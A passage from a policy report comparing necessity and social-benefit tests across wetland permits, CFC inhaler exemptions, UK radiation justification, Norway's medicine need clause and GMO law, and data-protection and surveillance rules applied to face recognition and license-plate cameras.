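Judge George Pratt dissented. He argued that if developer A looked for a site while an alternative was available and developer B looked after it was gone, B could fill the swamp but A could not. The swamp would be just as valuable either way, so he thought the rule punished a developer without protecting the land. He also asked whether a company enters the market when it first considers an area, when it sends staff to find sites or when it makes an offer.

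The majority partly answered the first objection. It thought the EPA could judge Pyramid by the choices open to DeBartolo, which could have chosen North Attleboro when it bought the swamp. That would stop a developer from escaping the rule by selling the land to a newcomer, but it would not cover a latecomer with its own separate plan. The Columbia comment calls the market-entry theory illusory and traces the whole dispute to the guidelines' loose definition of "available". The rival's purchase options may only have made the North Attleboro site more expensive, and the guidelines do not specify how much more a developer should have to pay.

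The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1989. Newspapers had reported in 1986 that Pyramid planned to join New England Development in building on the North Attleborough site. The swamp survived, and a mall opened in North Attleborough in 1989.

### How often the Corps refuses

Outright refusals are rare in the available counts. The EPA reported to Congress on the notices it received for individual permits, which require project-by-project review. The table combines its figures for November 2014 (EPA, 2015) and July 2015 (EPA, 2016).

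| Outcome | November 2014 | July 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Notices received | 200 | 143 |
| Permit issued | 31 | 12 |
| Permit denied | 0 | 0 |
| Application withdrawn | 8 | 8 |
| Still in process | 151 | 123 |

The outcomes for November 2014 add up to 190, and the EPA does not explain the other ten in its summary. Applicants withdrew 16 (27%) of the 59 applications that had a final result in the two months. Those 59 are unlikely to be typical, because easy cases finish first. The Attleboro application took about nine months to reach even a recommendation of refusal. The true denial rate must be above zero, and the share of withdrawals could be higher or lower than 27%.

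Vetoes are rarer still. The EPA's fact sheet *Veto Authority* lists 14 between 1972 and January 2023, 11 of them between 1981 and 1990. The Corps authorizes about 74,000 activities a year, but it approves most of them without an individual comparison with other sites. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army Corps of Engineers’ Nationwide Permits Program* (2017) reports that more than 97% of the Corps' regulatory workload goes through general permits, which approve whole classes of minor activity in advance. The latest set, in the Army Corps of Engineers' *Reissuance and Modification of Nationwide Permits* (2026), covers activities with no more than minimal harm.

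As with environmental review, these figures don't show how many projects changed. A developer may shrink a housing estate until it qualifies for a general permit, or move a road after a warning from the Corps, and both count as approvals. Earlier data are incomplete. When the Environmental Working Group, an advocacy organization, requested the Corps' records of issued, denied and withdrawn permits in 1994, data were available for only 27 of 36 offices.

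The government is now trying to reduce the burden of the test. A March 2026 executive order directs the Corps and the EPA to revise section 404 permitting to help housing construction, according to the National Association of Wetland Managers' *Tracking Federal Policy Developments Affecting Wetlands and Other Aquatic Resources* (2026). The two agencies are also reconsidering which streams and wetlands the Clean Water Act covers. This matters because a developer whose wetland falls outside the act does not have to look for an alternative. The agencies received roughly 220,000 comments on a November 2025 proposal and asked for views on further options in September 2026, as Sidley's *EPA and the Army Corps Seek Comment on Another WOTUS Alternative* (2026) reports.

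### Essential uses under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol bans the production and import of new chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The ban took effect in January 1996 for developed countries and in 2010 for developing countries. Governments can ask for an exemption for an essential use. Under Decision IV/25, which the treaty's members adopted in 1992, a use is essential only if it is "necessary for the health, safety or is critical for the functioning of ..." and there is no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment.

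Even for an essential use, new production is allowed only if the country has taken all economically feasible steps to reduce the use and its emissions, and existing or recycled stocks are insufficient. Halons, for example, are used to fight fires. Members allowed no new halon production for essential uses in developed countries in 1994, because substitutes existed for most purposes and enough halon was already in storage.

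A company that wants an exemption must persuade its own government to nominate the use and a quantity, since it cannot apply to the treaty's members directly. An international panel of technical experts reviews the nomination, and the members decide on it at their annual meeting. The exemption covers a fixed tonnage for a stated year, so a government that still needs one afterward must submit a new nomination.

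### Asthma inhalers

Metered-dose inhalers became the main exemption. They use a pressurized gas to deliver a measured amount of medicine to the lungs, and for decades that gas was a CFC. In the late 1990s the world used about 500 million of these inhalers a year, each with roughly 20 grams of CFC, or around 10,000 tonnes in total.

Nobody disputed that asthma treatment was necessary for health, but it was harder to decide when a substitute for CFC inhalers had become good enough. Manufacturers had to make sure that the medicine mixed with the new propellant and that the valve released the right dose, and regulators wanted clinical trials of the result. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first CFC-free inhaler for albuterol, the most widely used asthma medicine, in 1996, but let CFC versions stay on sale until the end of 2008.

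Under rules the FDA adopted in 2002, an approved replacement ended the need for a CFC inhaler only if it contained the same active ingredient, treated the same condition and was about as convenient to use. There also had to be enough supply of the replacement and enough experience of its use, and it had to serve the patients who depended on the old product. The FDA applied these conditions to one medicine at a time, so some CFC inhalers remained on the US market until the end of 2013.

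The treaty's members lowered the permitted quantities as alternatives spread. They authorized 385 tonnes of CFCs for US inhalers in 2008, 282 in 2009, 92 in 2010 and none after that. China, which needed an exemption only from 2010, was allowed larger amounts.

| Year | China's authorized CFCs for inhalers, approximate tonnes |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 970 |
| 2011 | 740 |
| 2012 | 530 |
| 2013 | 390 |
| 2014 | 235 |
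| 2015 | 180 |
| 2016 | none |

These are ceilings and not measurements of use. Manufacturers could also draw on stockpiles, and governments could license less than the treaty allowed.

Patients bore some of the cost. The old albuterol inhalers had cheap generic versions, while the new ones were under patent. Anupam Jena and colleagues, writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2015, found that privately insured US patients paid an average of $13.60 per albuterol prescription in 2004, $25 just after the ban, and $21 by the end of 2010. Use of the inhalers fell slightly. A substitute can therefore work for nearly every patient and still leave some worse off, and an alternative that is "economically feasible" for a health system may be hard to afford for a person without good insurance.

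The new propellants, hydrofluorocarbons, do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the treaty's members agreed to reduce those too.

### The European Union's version

In April 2024 the European Commission published criteria that extend the idea of essential use from ozone-depleting gases to the "most harmful" chemicals, including those that cause cancer or disrupt hormones. The two conditions for an essential use closely follow those of the 1992 decision.

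The Commission changed the test for alternatives so that a substitute need not match the original's performance if it is safer and performs well enough for society to accept the result. A jacket that keeps out ordinary rain might be an acceptable substitute for one that also repels oil, although a firefighter may need the better protection. Officials therefore have to assess what the chemical does in a particular product and setting, not just whether the product is useful.

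The criteria are not binding until a law adopts them. The Commission intended to include them in a revision of REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, but missed its target of proposing that revision by the end of 2025. Minnesota had already put a similar test into law in 2023. From 2032, the state will ban products with intentionally added PFAS, a large family of long-lasting chemicals, unless the use passes that test.

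Chemical companies object above all to losing uses they can show are safe. Cefic, the European industry's trade association, has argued that regulators should consider safe use when deciding what to restrict. This is an argument for keeping a safety test and dropping the need test for products that pass it. The argument is strongest for a chemical that stays sealed inside a machine from manufacture to disposal, and weakest for one that persists for decades after it escapes, because a mistake about its safety would be hard to undo.

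Industry also considers the word "essential" too subjective to guide investment. Few people would call perfume critical for the functioning of society, but the 1992 decision includes cultural and intellectual aspects of society, and officials could disagree about what those cover. A company might spend years developing a product before learning whether it counted as essential. Supporters of the criteria reply that the present system is also slow and uncertain, because regulators must assess the risks of one use at a time.

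### Why CFCs were easier to replace than land

A propellant has one function, and engineers can measure whether another gas performs it by testing the dose, droplet size and effect on patients. Results from one country are useful in others. A building site, by contrast, gets much of its value from its location. Moving a mall five miles changes its customers, road access and competitors, so the developer can always point to some way the other site is worse.

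The treaty's members also had better sources of information than the Corps. Their expert panel looked at the same product in many countries and included people from industry who knew the technology. Companies that had invested in CFC-free inhalers had a commercial reason to show that the inhalers worked. The Corps relies mostly on the applicant for information about other land. In Attleboro, the company that knew most about the alternative site was the applicant's direct rival, and the area had room for only one mall.

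Annual exemptions made errors easier to correct. If members wrongly judged a substitute inadequate in 2010, they could reconsider in 2011 with another year of evidence, and the mistake would have added one year of emissions. The Corps, by contrast, usually decides once, and the developer then fills the wetland.

Finally, manufacturers knew that the ban on CFCs was coming and that any exemption would be temporary, so they had a reason to develop new substitutes. The wetland rule can encourage a developer to find another site, but the developer has to choose from the dry land that already exists in the area.

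## Tests of social benefit: radiation, medicines and modified organisms

The exemptions for CFCs depended mainly on whether a substitute existed. Some other laws require officials to judge how much good an activity or product does, even when it is safe enough to allow. Radiation protection begins with such a judgment, and Norway has made one for medicines and for genetically modified organisms. Critics call such a requirement a "fourth hurdle", because a new medicine normally has to clear only three: safety, quality and efficacy.

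### Why radiation protection starts with benefit

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of experts, recommends three principles in a fixed order. The first is justification, which requires an activity involving radiation to do more good than harm overall. The second is optimization, which requires doses to be as low as reasonably achievable, given economic and social factors. The third is dose limitation, which caps the dose any one person may receive from regulated sources, however useful the activity is.

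Regulators assume that any dose of radiation slightly raises the risk of cancer, so they consider the benefit of a use before applying dose limits. UK law limits a member of the public to 1 millisievert (mSv) a year from artificial sources, not counting medical treatment. The average person receives about 2.6 mSv a year from all sources, most of it natural.

Suppose a household product gives each user 0.01 mSv a year, a hundredth of the legal limit. If ten million people use it, the total dose is 100 sieverts a year. At the ICRP's rough figure of a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, each year of use would eventually cause about five deaths. The ICRP warns against treating such sums as forecasts, because the risk from tiny doses is very uncertain. But the example shows why keeping each person's dose under a limit is not enough to show that the product is worth having.

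The UK therefore bans some products whatever the dose. Nobody may add radioactive substances to toys, or to jewellery in which the radioactivity is only decorative. A watch with a tritium dial is legal because the glow lets the wearer read the time in the dark.

### How the UK approves a class of practice

UK ministers apply the first principle under *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004* (2004). The regulations originally treated a practice as justified if its economic, social or other benefits warranted the harm it might do to health. Since an amendment in 2018, the benefits must outweigh that harm. This is the net benefit rule, B > R, with the burden of proof on the applicant.

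The UK government's guidance, *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004* (2019, revised March 2023), tells applicants that they need not compare their practice with others that deliver the same benefits. A practice with a benefit of 3 and a harm of 1 therefore passes the justification test, even if a method without radiation would bring the same benefit and no harm. Alternatives can be considered later, because anyone may ask for a review of an existing practice when important new evidence appears about another technique with the same purpose.

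Ministers justify a class of practice once, rather than separately for each product or site. "Use of ionising radiation in smoke and fire detectors" is one class, so a company with a new smoke detector doesn't have to prove again that smoke detectors are useful. The company must still meet the other safety rules. Practices under way in the UK before February 6, 2018 generally count as existing classes and need no new decision, although ministers can review them. Medicine is an exception, because a doctor or other qualified professional must also justify each patient's exposure.

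Much of the argument is therefore about whether a practice falls within an existing class. In 2005 officials decided that a toaster with a built-in smoke detector belonged to the existing class for smoke detectors. The UK government's register lists 25 numbered applications received between December 2004 and March 2024. In 11 of them, the recorded outcome concerns only whether the practice was new.

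| Recorded outcome | Applications |
|---|---|
| Already covered by an existing class | 7 |
| Not covered by an existing class | 4 |
| Justified as a new class | 3 |
| Not justified | 1 |
| Withdrawn | 7 |
| No decision recorded | 3 |

Ministers thus ruled on benefit and harm in only four of the 25, approving three and refusing one. One approval covered two reactor designs. Another, in January 2024, allowed the Home Office to X-ray people whose age is in dispute, such as asylum seekers who say they are children. Much of the claimed benefit goes to the public rather than to the person who receives the dose, which the regulations permit because they count benefits to individuals or to society. By December 2025 the UK government's *Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation application register* (2013) also included applications to X-ray lorry cabs with the driver inside and to generate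 energy from nuclear fusion.

### A reactor accepted and a gas meter refused

In July 2024 the Nuclear Industry Association, a trade body, applied for a decision on a small reactor designed by Rolls-Royce SMR. The environment secretary found it justified on March 13, 2026, according to the UK government (2026). Both Houses of Parliament then had to approve regulations putting the decision into effect. A House of Lords committee debated them that July, according to Westminster Brief's *Justification Decision (Generation of Power by the RR SMR) Regulations 2026* (2026).

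The UK government's decision document lists low-carbon electricity, a more secure energy supply and jobs among the benefits. It cites an estimate that nuclear power emits 5.1 to 6.4 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour over its life cycle. The government weighs these benefits against radioactive waste, environmental damage, the risk of an accident and routine radiation doses to the public. Officials expect those doses to stay below 0.3 mSv a year for the people most exposed. One study cited in the document put the cost of a large nuclear accident in the UK at tens of billions of pounds, but the government considers such an accident very unlikely.

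Officials never totalled the reactor's benefits and harms. They acknowledged that nobody could yet determine the price of its electricity, which is a large part of its economic benefit. According to the guidance, the comparison will probably be subjective in most cases, because the benefits may be almost entirely economic and the harms entirely radiological. This subjectivity matters little if the benefits are far larger than the harms, as the environment secretary concluded they were. In a closer case, two reasonable ministers could reach opposite decisions from the same evidence.

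The regulations also require the deciding minister to be functionally separate from anyone promoting the practice. The environment secretary has therefore decided nuclear applications since 2020, while the energy department is responsible for nuclear policy. But both belong to the same government, which had awarded the project a grant of up to £210 million and chosen Rolls-Royce SMR as preferred bidder to build the country's first small reactors. It would have been awkward for the environment secretary to find that the reactor did more harm than good.

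Sentec, a company in Cambridge, designed a household gas meter that measured flow with a small americium source of the kind found in smoke detectors. In November 2010 it asked officials to treat the meter as part of an existing class of radiation use. One class already covered sealed sources used to measure flow, but in October 2012 UK ministers refused. They ruled that this class covered only non-domestic settings such as factories, and that putting the sources into perhaps millions of homes could change the balance of benefit and harm. They also ruled that the meter did not belong with smoke detectors, because it was not itself a safety device.

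Sentec had meanwhile applied for approval of the meter as a new class, but the energy secretary refused in January 2013. According to the UK government's decision, gas would flow over the source for 20 years or more, and traces of mercury in the gas might damage the material containing the source. Sentec's evidence suggested that the risk of a leak was low, but nobody had physically tested the source in those conditions. In the worst case, a leak could go unnoticed for a long time and expose people to more than the accepted doses.

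Sentec had given no figures of its own for the benefits. It cited the government's estimates of what smart meters would save, but officials replied that a smart meter could deliver those savings with any accurate flow sensor. They counted only what this sensor would add, such as a cheaper or longer-lasting meter. In practice, they compared the meter with its alternatives, although their guidance did not require it. It is hard to see how they could have avoided this, because a new product that does the same job as existing ones adds a benefit only where it improves on them.

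Defining classes narrowly makes decisions more careful but also leads to repetition. Ministers had already justified several large reactors that, like the Rolls-Royce design, use ordinary water for cooling, and about a fifth of the 50 people and groups who answered the consultation thought the new design belonged to an existing class. An independent review of nuclear regulation in 2025 recommended treating all light-water reactors as justified. The government agreed with the aim and plans a single application to cover them all, according to the lawyers Truman and McCormack in *Rolls‑Royce SMR receives positive justification decision*. A regulator that approved classes of AI deployment would also have to decide how broadly to define them.

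### Norway's need clause for medicines

From 1941 until the end of 1993, a company could sell a medicine in Norway only if the authorities thought the country needed it. Hobæk and Lie (2019), in *Less Is More*, traced the history of this "need clause" through the archives of the Norwegian health authorities. A 1928 law already required approval before sale, mainly to stop what its drafters called a flood of bogus drugs. Parliament added the word "needed" in 1938 with hardly any debate, and the clause took effect three years later.

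The law never defined need. Karl Evang, the director of health from 1938 to 1972, decided each application with a council of doctors and pharmacists, and a board of five later shared the task. Their successors deliberately left the term undefined so that they could adapt it. For a copy of an existing drug, need depended mostly on how many brands of the same substance there already were. Officials usually allowed a few, enough to secure supply and some price competition, and they normally counted a cheaper version as needed.

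Norwegian officials could be much stricter about new drugs that resembled existing ones. During the 1970s, companies developed many cephalosporins, a family of antibiotics. Norway registered three between 1965 and 1971, and by 1979 it had refused at least ten more. To meet the need requirement, a new cephalosporin had to be the best choice for some group of patients among all the antibiotics on sale, including penicillin. Officials feared that doctors would overprescribe the new drugs and help bacteria become resistant. They used the need clause to prevent this harm, which a safety test on individual patients would miss.

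Brooks and Geyer (2016), in *Whatever happened to the Norwegian Medical Need Clause?*, report that in later years officials considered the need for a drug first and went no further if they found none, which left them more time for important drugs. If they approved the drug, they negotiated its price. Approval lasted five years, after which the company had to show again that the drug was safe, effective and needed. Interviewees told Brooks and Geyer that losing this time limit did more damage than any other part of the reform that ended the clause.

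Between 1981 and 1983 the authorities rejected about 40% of applications. Lack of need played a part in 60% of those rejections, or roughly a quarter of all applications. The UK's radiation register shows a much lower rate of refusal for lack of need, though Norwegian officials were judging single products and not whole classes.

Doctors could still get a refused drug by applying for a special licence to use unapproved medicines, and officials rarely said no. They granted 16,000 licences in 1977, and the drugs involved made up 2.4% of the country's spending on medicines and as much as 20% in some large hospitals. The licences protected patients with unusual needs. But Norway relied on other countries to allow the sale of drugs it had refused, because doctors would have had nowhere to get them if every country had done the same. Brooks and Geyer suggest that Norway may have been free-riding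 on its neighbors' looser rules.

### What the clause did for health and cost

Norway had few medicines. A survey in 1986–87 found about 2,000 brands there and 11,000 in Germany, and a later comparison gave a range of 7,000 to 25,000 products for European countries outside the Nordic region. These counts are hard to compare because some countries may list each strength of a tablet separately. The other Nordic countries also had short lists but no explicit need clause, so the clause can explain only part of the gap. Even without such a clause, Sweden and Iceland sometimes refused drugs as not "medically justified".

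The strongest argument that the clause improved health is about antibiotics. Norway has had less antibiotic resistance than most countries, and Hobæk and Lie think the clause helped by keeping doctors from getting used to prescribing newer, broader drugs. But the officials and specialists who refused new antibiotics also taught doctors, wrote independent drug guides and restricted some drugs to hospitals, and nobody has separated the clause's effect from that of this other work. Among other drugs, benoxaprofen and ticrynafen never became generally available in Norway. Other countries approved them, then withdrew them after serious side effects.

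Norway dropped the clause in 1994, which gives a rough test of its effect on cost. One forecast was that the number of products would rise from 2,200 to between 3,000 and 4,000 within a few years. Brooks and Geyer found steady growth with no sudden jump, although the authorities did approve more drugs that closely resembled existing ones. Prices fell between 1994 and 2004. In 2011 Norway spent less than half as much on medicines as the average for wealthy OECD countries.

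This suggests that the clause was not essential to low spending, but it doesn't show that the clause had no effect. Norway changed its price controls at about the same time, and hospitals and public insurers took over many of the decisions about which drugs were worth having. The clause also didn't stop people from taking more medicine. Consumption rose by about 50% between 1988 and 1997, from 777 million standard daily doses to 1,162 million, and the clause was in force for most of that period.

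The effect on innovation is also uncertain. Supporters argue that companies would put more effort into real advances if near-copies could not reach the market. The opposing view, published in a 1985 *British Medical Journal* article, was that short lists like Norway's were incompatible with a drug industry that does its own research. Norway's experience is not enough to show which view is right, because its market was too small to influence what large foreign companies chose to develop.

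### Why Norway gave it up

In 1992 Norway signed the agreement on the European Economic Area (EEA), which let it join the European Community's single market without becoming a member. Community law allowed governments to judge a medicine only on quality, safety and efficacy, so Norway had to give up its need clause, which stopped applying in January 1994. The Community had considered a need clause of its own in 1963 but dropped it under heavy pressure from industry.

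The government fought harder for its monopoly on alcohol sales than for the clause. People interviewed by Brooks and Geyer believed it gave way on medicines partly to win concessions elsewhere. Torbjørn Mork, then director of health, defended the clause in public and accused ministers of going further than the agreement required. Few others defended it, because hardly anyone outside the health service knew what it did. For fifty years officials had made their decisions behind closed doors, without published criteria or any real right of appeal. The secrecy had also shielded them from lobbying.

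### Norway's Gene Technology Act

Norway kept a test of social benefit for genetically modified organisms. Under the Gene Technology Act of 1993, officials may approve the release of a modified organism only if it poses no danger to health or the environment. They must also give considerable weight to whether the release is ethical, benefits society and promotes sustainable development.

Regulations from 2005 define benefit, which the need clause never did. Assessors consider whether there is demand for the product, whether it would help solve a social problem, whether it is significantly better than similar products already on sale, and whether something else would solve the problem better. The last two questions require a comparison with alternatives, which the UK's test for radiation does not. The Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board advises the government on all four questions.

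Norway has banned several genetically modified products that the European Union had approved, including varieties of maize, oilseed rape and chicory, and its farmers grow no modified crops commercially. It based the bans largely on risks, such as genes for antibiotic resistance or the spread of modified plants, so it is hard to find a case in which lack of benefit alone decided the result. Norway has also approved purple carnations, modified for their color and imported as cut flowers, although they solve no social problem. This suggests that a small benefit is enough when the risk is negligible.

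Assessors often have little evidence of benefit. Most applications reach Norway through the EU's procedure, which concentrates on health and the environment. GenØk, a Norwegian biosafety center that reviewed many of them, regularly reported that companies had not supplied the information needed to judge social benefit or sustainability. A company that wants to sell maize across Europe has little reason to prepare a separate case for a market of five million people. A need test in one small country may therefore keep products out simply because no company applies.

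Unlike the need clause, this test survived the EEA agreement. Norway negotiated an adaptation that lets it use the grounds in its own act to ban an organism approved in the EU. Pressure for change has come instead from new gene-editing methods, which can make small changes to an organism without adding foreign genes. A government committee that reviewed the act in 2023 was divided over how far to relax the rules for organisms edited in this way.

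### The milk hormone and the fourth hurdle

The phrase "fourth hurdle" became prominent in a dispute over bovine somatotropin (BST), a hormone that makes cows give more milk. In the late 1980s, several American companies had learned to produce it with modified bacteria and wanted to sell it in Europe. The European Community already had more milk than it could sell and had imposed production quotas in 1984. Many farmers feared that BST would drive small dairies out of business.

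Because of milk quotas, the hormone BST could pass every test of efficacy and still bring Europe little that it wanted. Suppose BST raises a cow's yield by 10%. A farmer with 100 cows could sell 10% more milk without a quota, but under a quota could sell only the same amount as before, from about 91 cows. The farm would still save on feed and labor, but consumers would get no more milk.

The Community suspended sales of BST in 1990 and extended the ban several times, even though its committee on veterinary medicines gave a favorable opinion in 1993. The United States approved the hormone that year. In 1999 an EU scientific committee reported that BST increased udder infections, foot disorders and reactions at the injection site, and advised against its use. The EU made the ban permanent from January 2000 on grounds of animal health and welfare, and never formally adopted a fourth hurdle.

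To industry, the BST case showed the problems with judging products by their social benefit. Companies can design trials to prove that a product is safe and works, but not that society needs it. The answer may depend on who is in government and which producers would lose sales, and officials can use the test to protect local firms from foreign competition. The ban on BST had lasted nine years before the scientific report that justified making it permanent, so the EU appears to have made its decision before finding reasons for it.

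The charge of protectionism fits some of these cases better than others. The EU's ban on BST kept out a product made by American companies, but it did not stop imports of dairy products from treated cows, which a measure to shelter European farmers might have done. Other Nordic governments complained in the late 1980s that Norway's need clause was a barrier to trade, but Norway had only a small drug industry to protect, and the clause could be used against domestic companies too. The stronger complaint is that the clause allowed arbitrary treatment. Norwegian officials did not have to treat companies equally or explain their decisions, so a company with a good drug could not know in advance what would persuade them.

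Defenders of a fourth hurdle reply that politics influences decisions even without one. If officials may consider only safety, a government that dislikes a product for social reasons will look for a safety reason to ban it, and the public will debate cows' udders when the real concern is small farms. An explicit test at least lets people argue about the actual reasons. Norway's experience after 1994 gives this some support. Its medicines agency at first rejected ipilimumab, a drug for skin cancer, then allowed it after a campaign by patient groups. Brooks and Geyer take this as a sign that the new system was more exposed to political pressure than the old one.

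Most rich countries now judge the added value of medicines, though usually when they decide what to pay for. Since 2011, Germany has tied the price of a new drug to how well it performs against existing treatments. This form of the fourth hurdle is milder, because a patient or private insurer can still buy a drug that the public system won't fund. It works only where a public body pays most of the bill, because a government can't control the spread of a product by refusing to pay for it if people buy it themselves or get it free.

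## Necessity tests already applied to AI systems

Some uses of AI already must pass a test of need. European data protection law can forbid a face recognition system if a less intrusive method would work, and some California cities must make a similar finding before their police adopt surveillance technology. Governments also ask their departments what an AI system is for, and US utility regulators decide whether demand from data centers justifies a new power plant.

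### Necessity in data protection law

Article 35 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Regulation (EU) 2016/679, requires organizations to write an impact assessment before using information about identifiable people in ways likely to put people's rights at high risk. Examples include large-scale use of health records and systematic monitoring of public places. The organization must describe the project and its purposes, judge whether the project is necessary and proportionate to them, assess the risks and set out safeguards.

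Necessity depends on whether there are alternatives. In *How do we do a DPIA?*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, tells organizations to consider whether their plan helps to achieve its purpose and whether there is any other reasonable way to get the same result. Proportionality depends on whether the benefit is worth the intrusion, so a plan that is the only way to achieve its purpose can still fail if that purpose is trivial.

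The EU's national regulators have drafted a common form for these assessments, the EDPB's *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026). An organization filling it in is asked for evidence that its project is effective and the least intrusive option, for example by describing the alternatives it considered. It then compares the project's effect on people's rights with the benefits to those people and to society. One of the form's four possible conclusions is "rejected", which means the organization must abandon the project. The regulators took comments on the draft until June 2026, and Matheson's *EDPB adopts common DPIA template* reports that a proposed EU law could make the form compulsory.

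The organization completes the Article 35 assessment itself, so the process is mostly procedural, like an environmental impact statement. The organization must consult the regulator only if it can't reduce a high risk. If the regulator thinks the project would break the law, it has up to eight weeks to respond and can extend that by six weeks.

Other parts of the GDPR make necessity a substantive test. Article 9 bans using biometric data, such as face or fingerprint measurements, to identify people unless an exception applies. Most of the exceptions cover only what is "necessary" for a listed purpose. A regulator can therefore stop a project even if the organization has completed its assessment.

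### Clocking in at Serco Leisure

Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centers in the UK on behalf of community trusts, used face recognition to record when staff arrived and left. At two centers it also scanned fingerprints. The system covered more than 2,000 employees at 38 centers. In February 2024 the ICO (2024) ordered Serco and its partners to stop the scanning and destroy any biometric data they had no legal duty to keep, both within three months.

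The less intrusive alternative that decided the case was an ID card or fob. Serco had already considered cards and, according to Slaughter and May's *ICO’s Serco enforcement for biometric data use*, had found that cards and paper sign-in sheets were prone to error and had been misused. It had also argued in an impact assessment that it needed the scans to pay people correctly. The ICO accepted that Serco had to record working hours, but not that it had to use biometrics to do so. Serco had no evidence of widespread abuse and hadn't explained why it could not simply discipline staff who cheated. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the ICO's position was that Serco had not shown that ending the abuse was necessary rather than a further benefit to the company.

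Discipline matters because it improves the alternative to face recognition. Suppose that with cards alone, staff falsely claim 1% of paid hours. Disciplinary action would cut this to 0.4%, and face recognition would cut it to 0.1%. Face recognition then saves 0.9% of paid hours compared with cards alone, but only 0.3% compared with cards and discipline. UK officials reasoned similarly about Sentec's gas meter when they counted only what its radioactive sensor would add to an ordinary smart meter.

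Serco told Sports Management that its lawyers had said the system was legal, that staff had received it well and that the ICO had known about it for some years. By then the system had been running for nearly five years. A weakness of having organizations apply the test themselves is that a system that fails it can operate for a long time before a regulator intervenes.

### School registers in Sweden and school gates in France

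In autumn 2018 a school in Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, tested face recognition for taking attendance on 22 students for three weeks. A camera filmed them as they entered the classroom, and software compared the images with photographs on file. The school board said that taking attendance by hand took ten minutes per lesson and that the system would save the school 17,280 hours a year. At ten minutes per lesson, that saving would require almost 104,000 lessons a year, or 576 a day in a 180-day school year.

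*Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2019), the decision by the regulator Datainspektionen, reports the claimed saving but does not weigh it. The board had also argued that manual registers contained mistakes and that face recognition was the best method it had tested. Datainspektionen replied that schools can check attendance in ways that intrude less on students. It named no method, but the obvious one was the ordinary register, which the school had kept for anyone who opted out of the trial. Parents had consented, but the regulator held that students depend too heavily on their school for such consent to be voluntary.

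The board had to pay a fine of 200,000 kronor, about 20,000 euros. A Swedish appeal court upheld the fine in 2021, according to MLex's *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school* (2021).

Datainspektionen also held that the GDPR makes no exception for trials. This is a problem for anyone with a new technology, because a trial is often the best way to find out whether it works better than the old method. The board could have tested the system's accuracy on adult volunteers, but it would have learned little about how much time teachers would save in a real classroom.

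A French case shows more precisely how good the alternative has to be. In December 2018, the region around Marseille and Nice approved a trial of face recognition gates at two high schools. The French regulator objected that a badge check would be less intrusive, as AFP's *La Cnil s'oppose à la reconnaissance faciale à l'entrée* (2019) reported, and the trial never began. The Tribunal administratif de Marseille then annulled the region's decision in *La Quadrature du Net et autres* (2020). It ruled that the region had not shown that badges, backed up by video cameras if necessary, would be inadequate for controlling entry, a test that did not require badges to work as well as the gates. The court had other grounds too, including that head teachers, not the region, were responsible for supervising students.

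### Oakland's surveillance ordinance

Oakland, California, sets a different standard for alternatives. Its city council must approve each surveillance technology before a city department can buy or use it, and Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Adding Chapter 9.64 to the Oakland Municipal Code* (2018) lays down three findings that the council must make first:

- The benefits to the community outweigh the costs.
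- The proposal will safeguard civil liberties and civil rights.
- In the council's judgment, no alternative with a lower economic cost or less impact on civil liberties would be as effective.

The first finding is a net benefit test and the third is a comparison with alternatives, and both are substantive.

Suppose a face recognition gate stops 99 intruders out of 100 and a badge check stops 95. The Marseille court might well say that badges are good enough. Under Oakland's third finding, badges are no reason to reject the gate, because they are less effective. The Berkeley Municipal Code (2018) falls in between, since its test is whether a feasible alternative has "similar utility" and less impact. A city can nearly always describe its goal so that the new device is slightly better than the old method, so the small difference in wording between these tests may decide many cases.

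Before the council votes, the department that wants the technology has to publish a surveillance impact report. The report covers the technology's purpose, its cost, its effect on civil liberties and the experience of other places, including any failures. It must also summarize every alternative the department considered, whether or not it involved new technology, list its costs and benefits, and explain why it is inadequate. The city's Privacy Advisory Commission then has 90 days to make a recommendation to the council, which decides at a public hearing. Police can temporarily skip these steps in an emergency or at an event of at least 10,000 people that could attract national media attention.

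Some benefits are easier to prove than others. Oakland's transportation department, OakDOT (2025), could support its proposal for speed cameras by citing fewer deaths and serious injuries in hundreds of other cities. The case for automated license-plate readers, which record passing cars so that police can search for them, has been more controversial. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *March 4th PAC Agenda Packet* records an earlier debate in which the commission's chair proposed recommending a two-year ban on police use of the readers because of doubts about compliance and effectiveness.

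The readers came up again in 2025, when the police proposed a contract with Flock Safety. The privacy commission voted 4–2 against it in October, and a council committee split 2–2 in November, according to the Piedmont Exedra. But the full council approved the two-year contract 7–1 in December, according to KTVU's *Oakland approves contract with Flock Safety for license-plate cameras*. The city already had about 300 of the company's cameras, and the police wanted 40 more.

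Oakland's city council attached conditions to the camera contract, including amendments that bar federal agencies and police from other states from using the data, according to Kurrant's *Oakland Approves $2.25 Million Contract For Citywide AI Powered Cameras*. The contract terms also included financial penalties for data breaches, an idea Berkeley officials copied in their own agreement with Flock, according to the City of Berkeley's *Public Safety Technology* (2026). These conditions reduce the harm the cameras might do, but they don't affect whether the cameras solve enough crimes to be worth having. The resolution before the council also proposed to waive competitive bidding, according to the City of Oakland's *OPD Community Safety Cameras Policy And FLOCK Agreement*. Bidding is one of the few ways a city can learn what other companies would offer.

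The council makes the final decision, so it can approve a technology even if the privacy commission votes against it. The council also pays for the police and answers to voters who worry about crime, so it is judging its own purchase. UK radiation law tries to avoid this conflict of interest by separating the minister who decides on a practice from anyone who promotes it.

The ordinance lets the city correct mistakes. Each year the department must report on how it used a technology, what it cost and whether it worked. The commission then recommends that the city continue, change the rules or stop, according to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda Packet* (2026). These reviews can be brief. When the commission accepted the police report on drones for 2024, the minutes recorded the finding on benefits in one sentence, in which the chair said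 the benefits outweighed the cost (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, *Privacy Advisory Commission Agenda Packet*, 2025).

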